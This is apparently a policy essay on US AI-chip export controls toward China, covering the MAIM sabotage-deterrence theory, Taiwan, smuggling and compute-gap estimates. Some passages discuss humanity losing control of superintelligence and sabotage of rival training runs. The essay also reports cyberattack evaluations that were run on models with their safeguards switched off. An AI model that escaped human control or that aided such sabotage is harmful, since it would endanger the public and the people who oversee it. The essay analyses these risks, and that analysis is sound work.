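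Jervis did not think either model was right everywhere. Relaxing the controls would be a mistake if Beijing wants to dominate, but tightening them would be a mistake if it mainly fears being dominated.

### Economic retaliation

China can retaliate most easily through trade, because it controls supplies that American industry cannot quickly replace. It processes most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in electric cars and missiles. In the 2025 Cairo Review article *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo counted China's bans on critical minerals and rare earths as retaliation for the American controls. He expected the bans to halt production at some electric-car makers at first, and later to force Western countries to build entire supply chains of their own.

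In a 2020 speech that Pottinger quotes, Xi Jinping wanted foreign supply chains to depend more on China, as "a powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability" against anyone who might cut China off. Xi called this defensive, but Pottinger considers it offensive because Beijing has restricted trade with Australia, Norway, South Korea and others to make them change their policies. He wants Washington and its allies to stop China from becoming the OPEC of microchips, able to cut off the democracies' supply. Each side thus fears the other's control over its supplies and seeks more control over the other's in response, much as the spiral model predicts. Xi spoke two years before the October 2022 controls, so those controls cannot have created China's ambition, although Washington had already used export rules against the Chinese company Huawei.

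A trade dispute is still far from a war, but it becomes more dangerous if China loses its economic leverage. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, think that this leverage may diminish over time and that Beijing could consider more drastic steps as it feels more threatened. Each round of restrictions also gives the United States and China a reason to depend less on each other, which leaves them with less to lose from a conflict.

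### Sabotage and the theory of MAIM

A country that is behind in a race can speed up or slow the leader down. Chip denial makes it harder for China to speed up, so slowing the United States becomes relatively more attractive. Chinese agents might corrupt a training run or break into the systems that power and cool a data centre. In the extreme case, China might bomb a data centre.

*Superintelligence Strategy* turns this possibility into a theory of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They call the theory mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival building superintelligence, they argue, could either lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and gain the power to dominate everyone else. In a passage Michael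 Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they conclude that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". On this theory, states would sabotage any project that looked likely to put them at such a disadvantage, and if every power knew this, none would dare to try for a monopoly.

MAIM is partly a forecast that states will sabotage each other and partly advice on how to keep the sabotage under control. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) recommends that governments discuss which acts would provoke an attack, agree on a ladder of responses from mild to harsh, and let each other verify what they are doing. It also advises against protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a drastic escalation.

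Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang nevertheless favour strict chip security. They want governments to know where high-end AI chips are and to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. A threat to sabotage data centres would not stop a terrorist group with a stolen model and smuggled chips. Chip tracking also helps states check on each other, and Hendrycks and Khoja list location verification among the measures that could one day supplement spying.

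These reasons do not extend to keeping China far behind. If no superpower will accept a large disadvantage, a chip policy that imposed one would provoke the sabotage that MAIM predicts. Milder restrictions might slow China without alarming it as much, but they would not convince Beijing that it had lost. A strategist who accepts MAIM therefore has trouble using chip denial to force a bargain.

MAIM could even pressure the United States to bargain. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Oscar Delaney, Peter Wildeford sets out the premises this would need. China would have to believe that it could not flourish under American domination, and so be inclined to race while threatening sabotage. The United States would have to prefer conceding some AI development to fighting a war. Washington would then probably seek an agreement for both countries to slow down. Advocates of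 chip denial want a similar agreement, but in this scenario Chinese threats would bring it about, and the United States would lose the hope of total victory.

### What critics say about MAIM

In one of the main critiques, Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, say that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI depends on data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, on companies with lax security, and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. The two sides have different tasks in mind. A single successful intrusion could be enough to spoil one training run, but permanently stopping a country's AI development would take something close to a war.

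Critics also doubt that a state could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that nations will find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. RAND's researchers add that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose attacking at the point of an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that this might last only days or weeks, too short a time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months to years. They also deny that a threat needs a precise threshold. They point out that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying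 how destructive, and that no rival has taken down the American power grid.

The power grid is an easier case because everyone would notice if it failed. AI research passes from people to machines gradually, inside private companies. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents arguably already show the early stages of self-reinforcing progress. A rival would have to judge from abroad when AI had gone from helping with research to doing it fully autonomously, and a wrong guess could start a conflict.

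RAND's researchers also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. In the inequality p × V − C > 0, the threat lowers p, the chance of success, but adds little to C beyond the money wasted. A state that values the prize highly enough will still try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even then. If rivals threaten sabotage over the riskiest methods, the racing state has a reason to choose safer ones. Protecting its data centres would also use up resources, and ignoring repeated warnings would confirm its hostile intentions.

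The most serious criticism of MAIM is that it would make war more likely. Each side would watch the other's AI projects with what the RAND researchers call "an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to strike on ambiguous signs. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this danger exists, but blame it on the race to superintelligence. They write that without cooperation between rational states "escalation is unavoidable", and that agreed rules would at least make it less chaotic. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage and in one where the United States races for control of AI. They rate it low only in the outcome they favour, where countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development together. These ratings are their own judgments, but they count against the idea that sabotage makes a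 race safe.

Mazarr proposes instead that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own hard to disable by hiding, dispersing and defending them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making AI systems resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Well-defended data centres would protect a state attempting a sudden leap to dominance, if such a leap is possible, but if progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, they would mainly make an attack less tempting.

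### Taiwan

The easiest way to cut off the supply of the best AI hardware would be to stop production in Taiwan with a blockade or an invasion. Many people in Taiwan believe a "silicon shield" protects them, because China also needs their chips and would suffer if the factories closed.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the export controls weaken this shield. When Chinese and American companies both relied on TSMC for advanced chips, a war that stopped production would have hurt both. If only American companies get the chips, they would bear most of the loss, and China might catch up while they looked for replacements. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also tends to weaken the shield, since Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia depend on Taiwanese factories too.

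China's net gain from such a move could be written as

A − D − W,

where A is the advantage it gets from American companies losing chips, D the damage from losing chips itself, and W everything else that war would cost it, less whatever it values in taking the island. Chip denial raises A and lowers D. It does not bring D to zero, because China also buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan that the controls do not cover.

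Timing could add to the temptation. TSMC has begun to make advanced chips in Arizona, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in August 2025 that the chips would still have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging until American plants could do it. They thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. Until it does, a halt in Taiwanese chipmaking would do great harm to American AI. Afterwards it would do less, so a Chinese leader who wanted to cause that harm would have reason to act soon. Xi has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027.

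Even so, W is probably the deciding factor. It includes the risk of a war with the United States, which has nuclear weapons, and a huge shock to the Chinese economy. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves say that political considerations will matter most to Beijing, because the Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification. They add that China's economy is fragile, that its military has had corruption scandals, and that its leaders may think talk of human-level AI is overblown.

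Pottinger also thinks chips are unlikely to be a primary factor for or against an invasion, and he doubts that the silicon shield deters Beijing. He points out that Taiwan's chip factories, which some Chinese nationalists see as a reason to invade, would produce little without Taiwanese workers and constant foreign supplies. He thinks controls could make war less likely. In his view, an attack on Taiwan would be an act of optimism by Xi, and keeping China from becoming self-sufficient in chips might weaken Xi's confidence that the country could withstand the economic shock.

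This argument supports restricting the machines that make chips more than denying the chips themselves. Pottinger says that cutting off the flow of chips to China is not his main aim, although he would keep them out of weapons and supercomputers. China risks losing its chip imports if it goes to war, and Washington would give up that deterrent by cutting off AI chips completely.

Chip denial by itself is unlikely to cause an invasion. It could raise the risk if Chinese leaders already thought a blockade or invasion was feasible and believed that American AI was about to become decisive.

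### Fear of a sudden shift in power

A government can count its rival's aircraft and missiles with some confidence. It can also try to count chips, but that would not show how good the rival's algorithms are or what unreleased models its companies have. Rendall and colleagues point out that even developers' tests of AI models are imprecise and often inaccurate. Chip denial may add to the uncertainty, because Chinese companies that smuggle chips or rent them through intermediaries have a strong incentive to hide how much compute they have.

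Uncertainty of this kind can lead to war in several ways. In a dispute over Taiwan, for example, each government might refuse to compromise because it thinks its own AI is superior and expects to win. One of them might not know that the other had already broken into its military networks. Officials would also have little time to decide, and AI-generated data would arrive faster than they could check it.

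Fear of a future threat can be as dangerous as a misjudgment of the present. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI would soon be able to find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, they might worry that their nuclear weapons would be useless within a year. They might then be quicker to use them in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. James Fearon, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, thinks that countermeasures could keep nuclear weapons hidden, even from superintelligence. But leaders who wrongly believed their weapons were vulnerable could still act rashly.

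Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either country would deliberately start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might fail, and it is hard to imagine bombing a nuclear power's data centres to stop apparently harmless work. But they recall that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think something similar would be most likely if one country's AI was plainly improving itself rapidly.

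Mazarr doubts such a moment will come. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so neither country would suddenly face total defeat. Scientific discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still take time to build. If he is right, chip denial is less dangerous than its critics fear. It is also less useful for forcing a bargain, because Beijing would have no clear moment when it could conclude it had lost.

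### The three risks of racing

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue against racing to superintelligence in general. They do not call for an end to chip controls, though they treat the repeated loosening of those controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing. They think that when a country races, its rival may overtake it, war may break out, or humanity may lose control of AI altogether.

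Arms races have always carried the first two risks, but loss of control is new. Building powerful AI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely, so a race rewards whoever takes less care. Racing also diverts money and researchers from safety work, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together. Governments might accept a considerable risk of losing control if they thought defeat would be worse. One reckless competitor could cause a catastrophe even if the others were careful.

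Chip denial affects the three risks differently. It slows China, which makes China less likely to overtake the United States. It raises the risk of war if it makes Chinese leaders fear an American monopoly. Its effect on the risk of loss of control depends on how the Americans use their lead. They could slow down and do more safety research, as Amodei proposes, or keep racing just as fast.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a lead would bring the results Aschenbrenner expected. They write that he assumed the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm China with bearable losses. He also assumed that Washington would care about safety once it had won. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned, and they warn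 that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

The controls can also hinder cooperation more directly. According to The Cairo Review, Washington has blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which makes it harder for them to attend international AI conferences. Rendall and colleagues want Chinese experts to join international forums on AI safety and want countries to share solutions with their rivals. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States benefited because a Soviet weapon fired by accident could have hit an American city.

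### The danger of a China with equal compute

Supporters of chip denial can answer that its critics overstate how safe the alternative would be. If the United States sold China all the chips it wanted, the rivalry would continue, and China would have much more powerful AI, which might give it a decisive strategic advantage of its own. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first rests on this fear.

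Equality may not be peaceful either. Power transition theorists have argued since the 1950s that war between great powers is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leader, because each then has a real chance of winning. A clear American lead would make it less likely that both sides expect to win. An even race would also leave American developers no time to spare for safety, a danger Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to avoid by keeping a healthy lead.

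This reply is stronger in the case of Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that China's military is already bringing AI into autonomous weapons, operational planning and battlefield simulations. More compute could make it better at all three. Selling China chips might preserve the silicon shield a little longer, but the same chips could help Chinese commanders plan a successful invasion. In the expression above, D would rise while W fell, and W is probably the larger of the two.

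The reply works well as an argument against unrestricted sales. It works less well against proposals to give China equality under inspection, such as the AI Futures Project's plan, because inspection would let each country see what the other was doing with its chips. The reply also assumes that China would behave more calmly under a lasting American lead than it would as an equal, and the deterrence and spiral models differ on whether that is true.

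Triolo suggests a smaller step than equality. To build confidence as part of talks, Washington could ease its controls on some hardware, such as the chips used to run finished models. A supporter of denial would object that China could also use those chips to run automated AI researchers.

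## Whether withholding or selling chips gives Washington more leverage

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, think the United States should sell chips to China. They argue that Chinese companies that build on American chips will go on needing them, which gives Washington leverage over China. They also argue that if Washington cuts those companies off, they will buy from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and their money will help Huawei replace Nvidia.

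Supporters of denial answer that Beijing set out to replace American chips long before 2022 and would keep trying no matter what Washington sold. In their view, sales would only give China more computing power in the meantime.

### The case for keeping China dependent

Dependence on Nvidia comes from software as much as from hardware. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and a company that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to rewrite and retune much of its code. As long as Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei earns less, and fewer programmers find and fix the faults in its software.

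Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States "is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). But he also said the United States should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, so he does not want China to have equal chips. Selling China the H200, an older model, fits both principles.

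Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) extends the argument to the rest of the world. People across Latin America, Africa and the Middle East already use Huawei phones and other devices. If Huawei's AI chips became nearly as good as American ones, companies there might buy the whole system from Huawei. The commentary therefore recommends selling China good chips, though not the best, so that China has less incentive to improve its own.

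Huang has also argued that controls on computing power are futile. The Internet Governance Project (2026) agrees with him and summarises the reasoning, which is that China can use its other advantages to assemble enough compute anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about dependence. If China can easily do without American chips, selling them gives Washington little hold over it, and if it can't, withholding them does real damage. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* lists a similar pair of claims among the arguments for sales: that the chips on offer are too weak to matter, and that Chinese chips already match American ones.

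A consistent version of the case for selling would be that China can replace American chips, but only slowly and at great cost, and that Chinese companies will put off the effort if they can buy from Nvidia. That is plausible for the companies, but they need their government's permission to buy. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) explains why officials are unwilling to give it. They saw Washington permit the H20, ban it and permit it again within a few months, and expect the same to happen with the H200. They also have a precedent for accepting worse products while a domestic industry grows. China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payments market for years, although their networks were better, until its own UnionPay could match them.

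Paul Triolo, quoted in the commentary, writes that large purchases of the H200 would slow the adoption of Chinese alternatives and "reintroduce a dependency on a U.S.-controlled technology platform". Beijing apparently agrees with Huang that the sales would have this effect and has mostly refused them for that reason. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, although American officials had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips.

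### Self-reliance before and after 2022

China has pursued self-sufficiency in semiconductors since 2014 and has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, according to an Asia Society essay that defends the controls. In 2019 the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology. Four years later, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made with older equipment. (Smaller numbers of nanometres mean more advanced chips.)

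Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, adds that Chinese companies keep using American computing power where they can get it, while the government builds up domestic suppliers in case Washington cuts off access. Officials have told data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half their tools from Chinese toolmakers. Bresnick argues that a period of looser rules would not persuade Beijing to stop building up these suppliers, because it expects Washington to restrict chips again at some point.

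This reply shows that China would seek self-sufficiency under either policy, but not that it would get there equally fast. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a whole-of-nation effort in response to the controls and takes Huawei's recovery after 2019 as evidence that they will not stop Chinese innovation in the longer run. The controls also gave private companies a commercial reason to buy chips from Huawei. Alibaba and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing and would rather not depend on it, but they could no longer buy Nvidia's best products. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, an opinion piece, reports that Huawei expects 12 billion dollars in AI-chip revenue in 2026, up from 7.5 billion in 2025.

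But revenue in a market without Nvidia is a poor measure of how much computing power Huawei can supply. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two companies' published plans. Nvidia's best chip was then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expected the gap to grow to seventeen times by late 2027. Under Huawei's plan, its 2026 chips would perform fewer operations per second than its best 2025 chip. McGuire suggested that SMIC was struggling to make the better 2025 chip, and that TSMC may have made many of the earlier chips. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC had illicitly produced nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon from which chips are assembled, for Huawei's Ascend line.

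SMIC has since moved beyond 7 nanometres, but the Asia Society essay reports that its 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and yields about a third as many working chips. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei's output. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 chips, the American government's figure, to about 800,000. For 2026, Bresnick puts output at 750,000 of the newest chips, which together would have less than one percent of the computing capacity that Huawei's American competitors will produce.

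If denial backfires, most of the damage will come around 2031 or later. Denying China finished chips increases demand for Huawei's products, but Huawei already can't make enough of them, so the extra demand cannot yet have produced many extra chips. It can, however, pay for research that produces results later. Huawei says that a new design, which stacks chips on top of each other, will match TSMC's 1.4-nanometre performance by 2031. A strategist who expects AI to be decisive before 2030 may accept the risk of backfire, while one who expects a long competition has more reason to worry.

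Some critics of the chip bans would keep the controls on chipmaking machines. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, argues that the bans hasten China's rise, but praises the cooperation with Japan and the Netherlands that keeps the most advanced lithography equipment out of China. Selling chips but withholding the machines is a more coherent plan than selling everything, because Chinese companies could buy American chips while Chinese chipmakers still lacked the tools to make substitutes. According to the Asia Society essay, Triolo would go further and lift the controls on memory chips. That would relieve Huawei's worst shortage and so reduce the dependence that sales are supposed to create.

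### Earlier technology controls

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a joint committee, CoCom, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union copied Western computers but stayed years behind. However, *High Technology Competition* points out that the Soviet Union had a separate economic system, whereas China's supply chains are closely tied to American industry. American companies lost little by not selling to Moscow, and Moscow had few ways to retaliate through trade. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that computing power then depended almost entirely on hardware, while AI developers today can also make progress with better algorithms.

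Critics of export controls often cite satellites. In 1999, the United States began to regulate exports of commercial satellites as it did weapons, after American companies had given China technical help following failed rocket launches. European manufacturers responded by offering satellites without American parts, and American companies lost business. Congress allowed looser rules in 2013, though not for China. The American Action Forum argues more generally that when American technology controls are stricter than those of Europe and Asia, foreign suppliers fill the gap.

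No such supplier exists yet for AI chips, and a new one would need equipment that the United States and its allies control. Huawei is the obvious candidate, but it can't meet demand in China. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. Selling Nvidia chips to China might help Huawei abroad, since Huawei could then export chips that Chinese companies would otherwise buy.

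### Efficiency and the lag of Chinese models

Chatham House's main objection is that hardware no longer determines how good a country's AI is. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes an early example, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which was one of the best open models of its time and was trained on Nvidia's weakened H20 chip. Tencent used a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the model work on each piece of text, and did much of the arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers. It also spread the model across many chips, using the H20's large memory.

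Better methods also help countries with many chips. If a country's effective compute is its stock of chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, a new method that doubles efficiency in both China and America leaves the ratio between them unchanged. With a tenth of America's chips, China would need methods ten times as efficient to match America's effective compute. It would also have to stop American companies from adopting those methods, but Chinese laboratories publish many of them.

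Efficient training also does not remove the need for compute to serve customers. The Asia Society essay reports that demand overwhelmed Zhipu AI's servers after it released a model in December 2025, so the company had to limit new registrations for its coding product to 20 percent of the previous daily number. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to compute is its biggest constraint.

Even so, Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the gap in chip numbers would suggest. In June 2026, Brookings put the lag at several months. Two months later, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China level with a group of rich democracies in AI models, but far behind them in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

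The gap is wider on some difficult tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the results of tests that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test asked models to exploit 41 recent vulnerabilities in software that web browsers use. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network that an attacker had to cross in 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have got these results. The tests also covered only cyberattacks. Still, they suggest that models with similar scores on general benchmarks can differ greatly in an ability that matters to governments.

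How much such a lag matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) argued that progress had plateaued and that strict controls therefore made less sense. It conceded that a blockade might have been justified if superintelligence had been close and had required chips that only the United States had.

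That premise no longer holds after AI's progress in 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that by March the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, up from almost none eighteen months earlier. An Anthropic model later found, on its own, critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. By December, Rhodium Group thought that AI systems able to build their successors without human help might be near. On the commentary's own reasoning, the case for loosening the controls is now weaker. The separate argument that China no longer trusts American suppliers is unaffected, because it does not depend on how fast AI improves.

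### Smuggling and remote access

Chatham House also objects that chips reach China despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much compute smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

It used two methods. The first started from the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of dealers on the Chinese grey market by the amount each is likely to sell. Their central estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000. Combined, they gave 660,000, or about a third of China's compute, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

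Trade records suggest that the smuggling continued in 2026. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are sent, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reported 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan did. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that no rule forbids, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of 350,000 to 450,000 dollars each, which suggests they are AI systems. The paper estimates this trade at 11 billion dollars or more in 2026. For 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found a pattern consistent with over 3 billion dollars' worth of chips smuggled through Malaysia.

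Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

Remote access is even harder to measure, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Brookings considers this rental marginal, but even King's lower figure is about as large as Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

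Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the Commerce Department has since blacklisted, shows how the two channels can overlap. It bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even so, Grunewald observes, this one company bought over three times as many Nvidia chips as mainland China had received under the H200 policy.

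Smuggling weakens Washington's bargaining position, because Washington can't offer China computing power that China already gets from smugglers. It is also evidence that Chinese companies still want American chips, since smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI.

Defenders of the controls conclude that Washington should enforce them better. The Asia Society essay objects that the present system relies on paper declarations, which smugglers have evaded by relabelling shipments in a rented warehouse. It supports a bill that would require exporters to verify where their chips are. A November 2026 rule blocks much remote access to chips, although, according to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

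### How large the compute gap is

Estimates of the compute gap, the ratio of American firms' computing power to Chinese firms', range from about 3 to over 100, mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | American to Chinese ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, projection for the end of 2025 | Number of AI chips each country has, without smuggled chips or foreign clouds | 3 to 1 |
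| AI Frontiers, April 2026 | Total computing power of each country's chips | 9 to 12 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group, December 2026, for 2027 | Computing power installed in the United States and all that is available to Chinese firms | 6 or 7 to 1 without stricter enforcement |
| McGuire, December 2025, for 2026 | Computing power that Nvidia and Huawei produce in a year, with generous assumptions about Huawei | About 25 to 1 |
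| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | American and Huawei production in a year, adjusted for performance | 43 to 111 to 1 |

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China. It counted a weak Chinese chip the same as a powerful American one, so its ratio understates the American advantage in computing power. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) weights each chip by its performance and gets a much larger ratio. The ratio is larger still in the Institute for Progress estimates that David Feith cites in a paper for the Hudson Institute, which put American production at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000.

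The last two rows compare a year's production, which gives a poor idea of what Chinese companies can use today. They also have chips they imported before the controls, weakened chips that Nvidia sold them legally, smuggled chips and rented ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that all these sources total about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. King's post puts the holdings of the main American cloud companies at around 16 million. The ratio between the two is 5.7, close to Rhodium Group's, though both figures include the chips that Chinese companies rent from American clouds.

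Production figures are more useful for predicting the future. If the United States keeps adding compute at 25 times China's rate, the ratio of their total compute will also move towards 25 to 1 as old chips wear out, unless China can keep importing chips or renting compute. Chinese leaders could therefore conclude from the same facts either that their country has a sixth of America's compute or that it is falling further behind every year.

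### One laboratory with enough chips

The country with more chips overall may not build the most capable model. CSIS argues that China needs only enough compute in one place for one laboratory to match the best American ones. When CSIS made its projection, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, a number China could already assemble. CSIS thought China could also keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips, and perhaps to a million.

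Beijing could narrow the American lead by concentrating chips in a single laboratory. On CSIS's totals, if five American companies shared 14.3 million chips equally, each would have about 2.9 million, while a Chinese laboratory given half of China's 4.6 million would have 2.3 million. Each company's lead over the laboratory would be about 1.25 to 1, compared with a national ratio of 3 to 1. The gap is wider if chip quality is taken into account: with a national advantage of 10 to 1 in computing power, each American company would still have four times as much as the Chinese laboratory.

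Concentrating the chips would also have drawbacks. Alibaba, Tencent and others own many of them and need them to serve customers. Combining different kinds of chips in one training run is difficult. CSIS expects the strategy to stop working eventually, since a single frontier model may require millions of chips by 2030.

The possibility still helps to explain why Chinese models have stayed so close. According to McGuire, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A country with a sixth of America's compute, used in the same way and no more efficiently, would take about 15 months to reach the size of today's American training runs (log 6 / log 4.2 = 1.25 years). Chinese models lag by several months, so China must be making up the difference somehow, by concentrating its chips, using better methods or learning from American models.

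A large national gap might therefore not convince Beijing that it has lost, because it could still hope that one well-supplied laboratory would keep up. CSIS also expects China to conceal its large clusters, for instance at industrial sites that already use a lot of electricity, and thinks American officials could learn of a major advance one or two years late.

### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

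Rhodium Group estimated how the compute gap would develop under two American policies. In the first, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The researchers believe either policy makes sense only if Washington first stops smuggling and unregulated rental.

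Under the transactional approach, the gap between American and Chinese compute peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and then falls. Robust enforcement doubles it from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1 in 2027. If American compute stayed the same, doubling the gap would mean that Chinese companies had half the compute they otherwise would. That reduction is close to the share Grunewald attributes to smuggling and rental, but enforcement can't remove smuggled chips that are already in China.

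By 2030, the result depends heavily on how many chips China makes for itself.

| American policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Robust enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Enforcement makes the American advantage more than three times as large as it would be under the transactional approach if Chinese factories do badly, but only 1.7 times as large if they do well. The advantage is the same under both policies if China's output grows fast under enforcement but slowly under the transactional approach.

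That last case is the strongest form of the backfire argument, in which denial is the sole reason China succeeds in making chips. Even then, on these figures, the United States would be no worse off in 2030 than if it had sold access. If denial only made Chinese success more likely, the United States could expect a larger lead from enforcing the controls than from selling access. To show that denial would leave the United States with a smaller lead, critics would have to argue that Chinese output could grow even faster than in Rhodium Group's optimistic case, or that the harm would come after 2030.

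The researchers think a middle path is more likely than either scenario because of fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House. On that path, China would keep building its own chip industry, and the United States would get neither the full gap with China nor a dependable customer there.

### Chips that Washington can take back

Washington can only threaten to take away what China is getting, so a larger gap between the two countries does not necessarily give it more leverage. The advocates of sales have a better case on this point, but their argument supports renting chips to China more than selling them, because China would keep any chips it had already bought.

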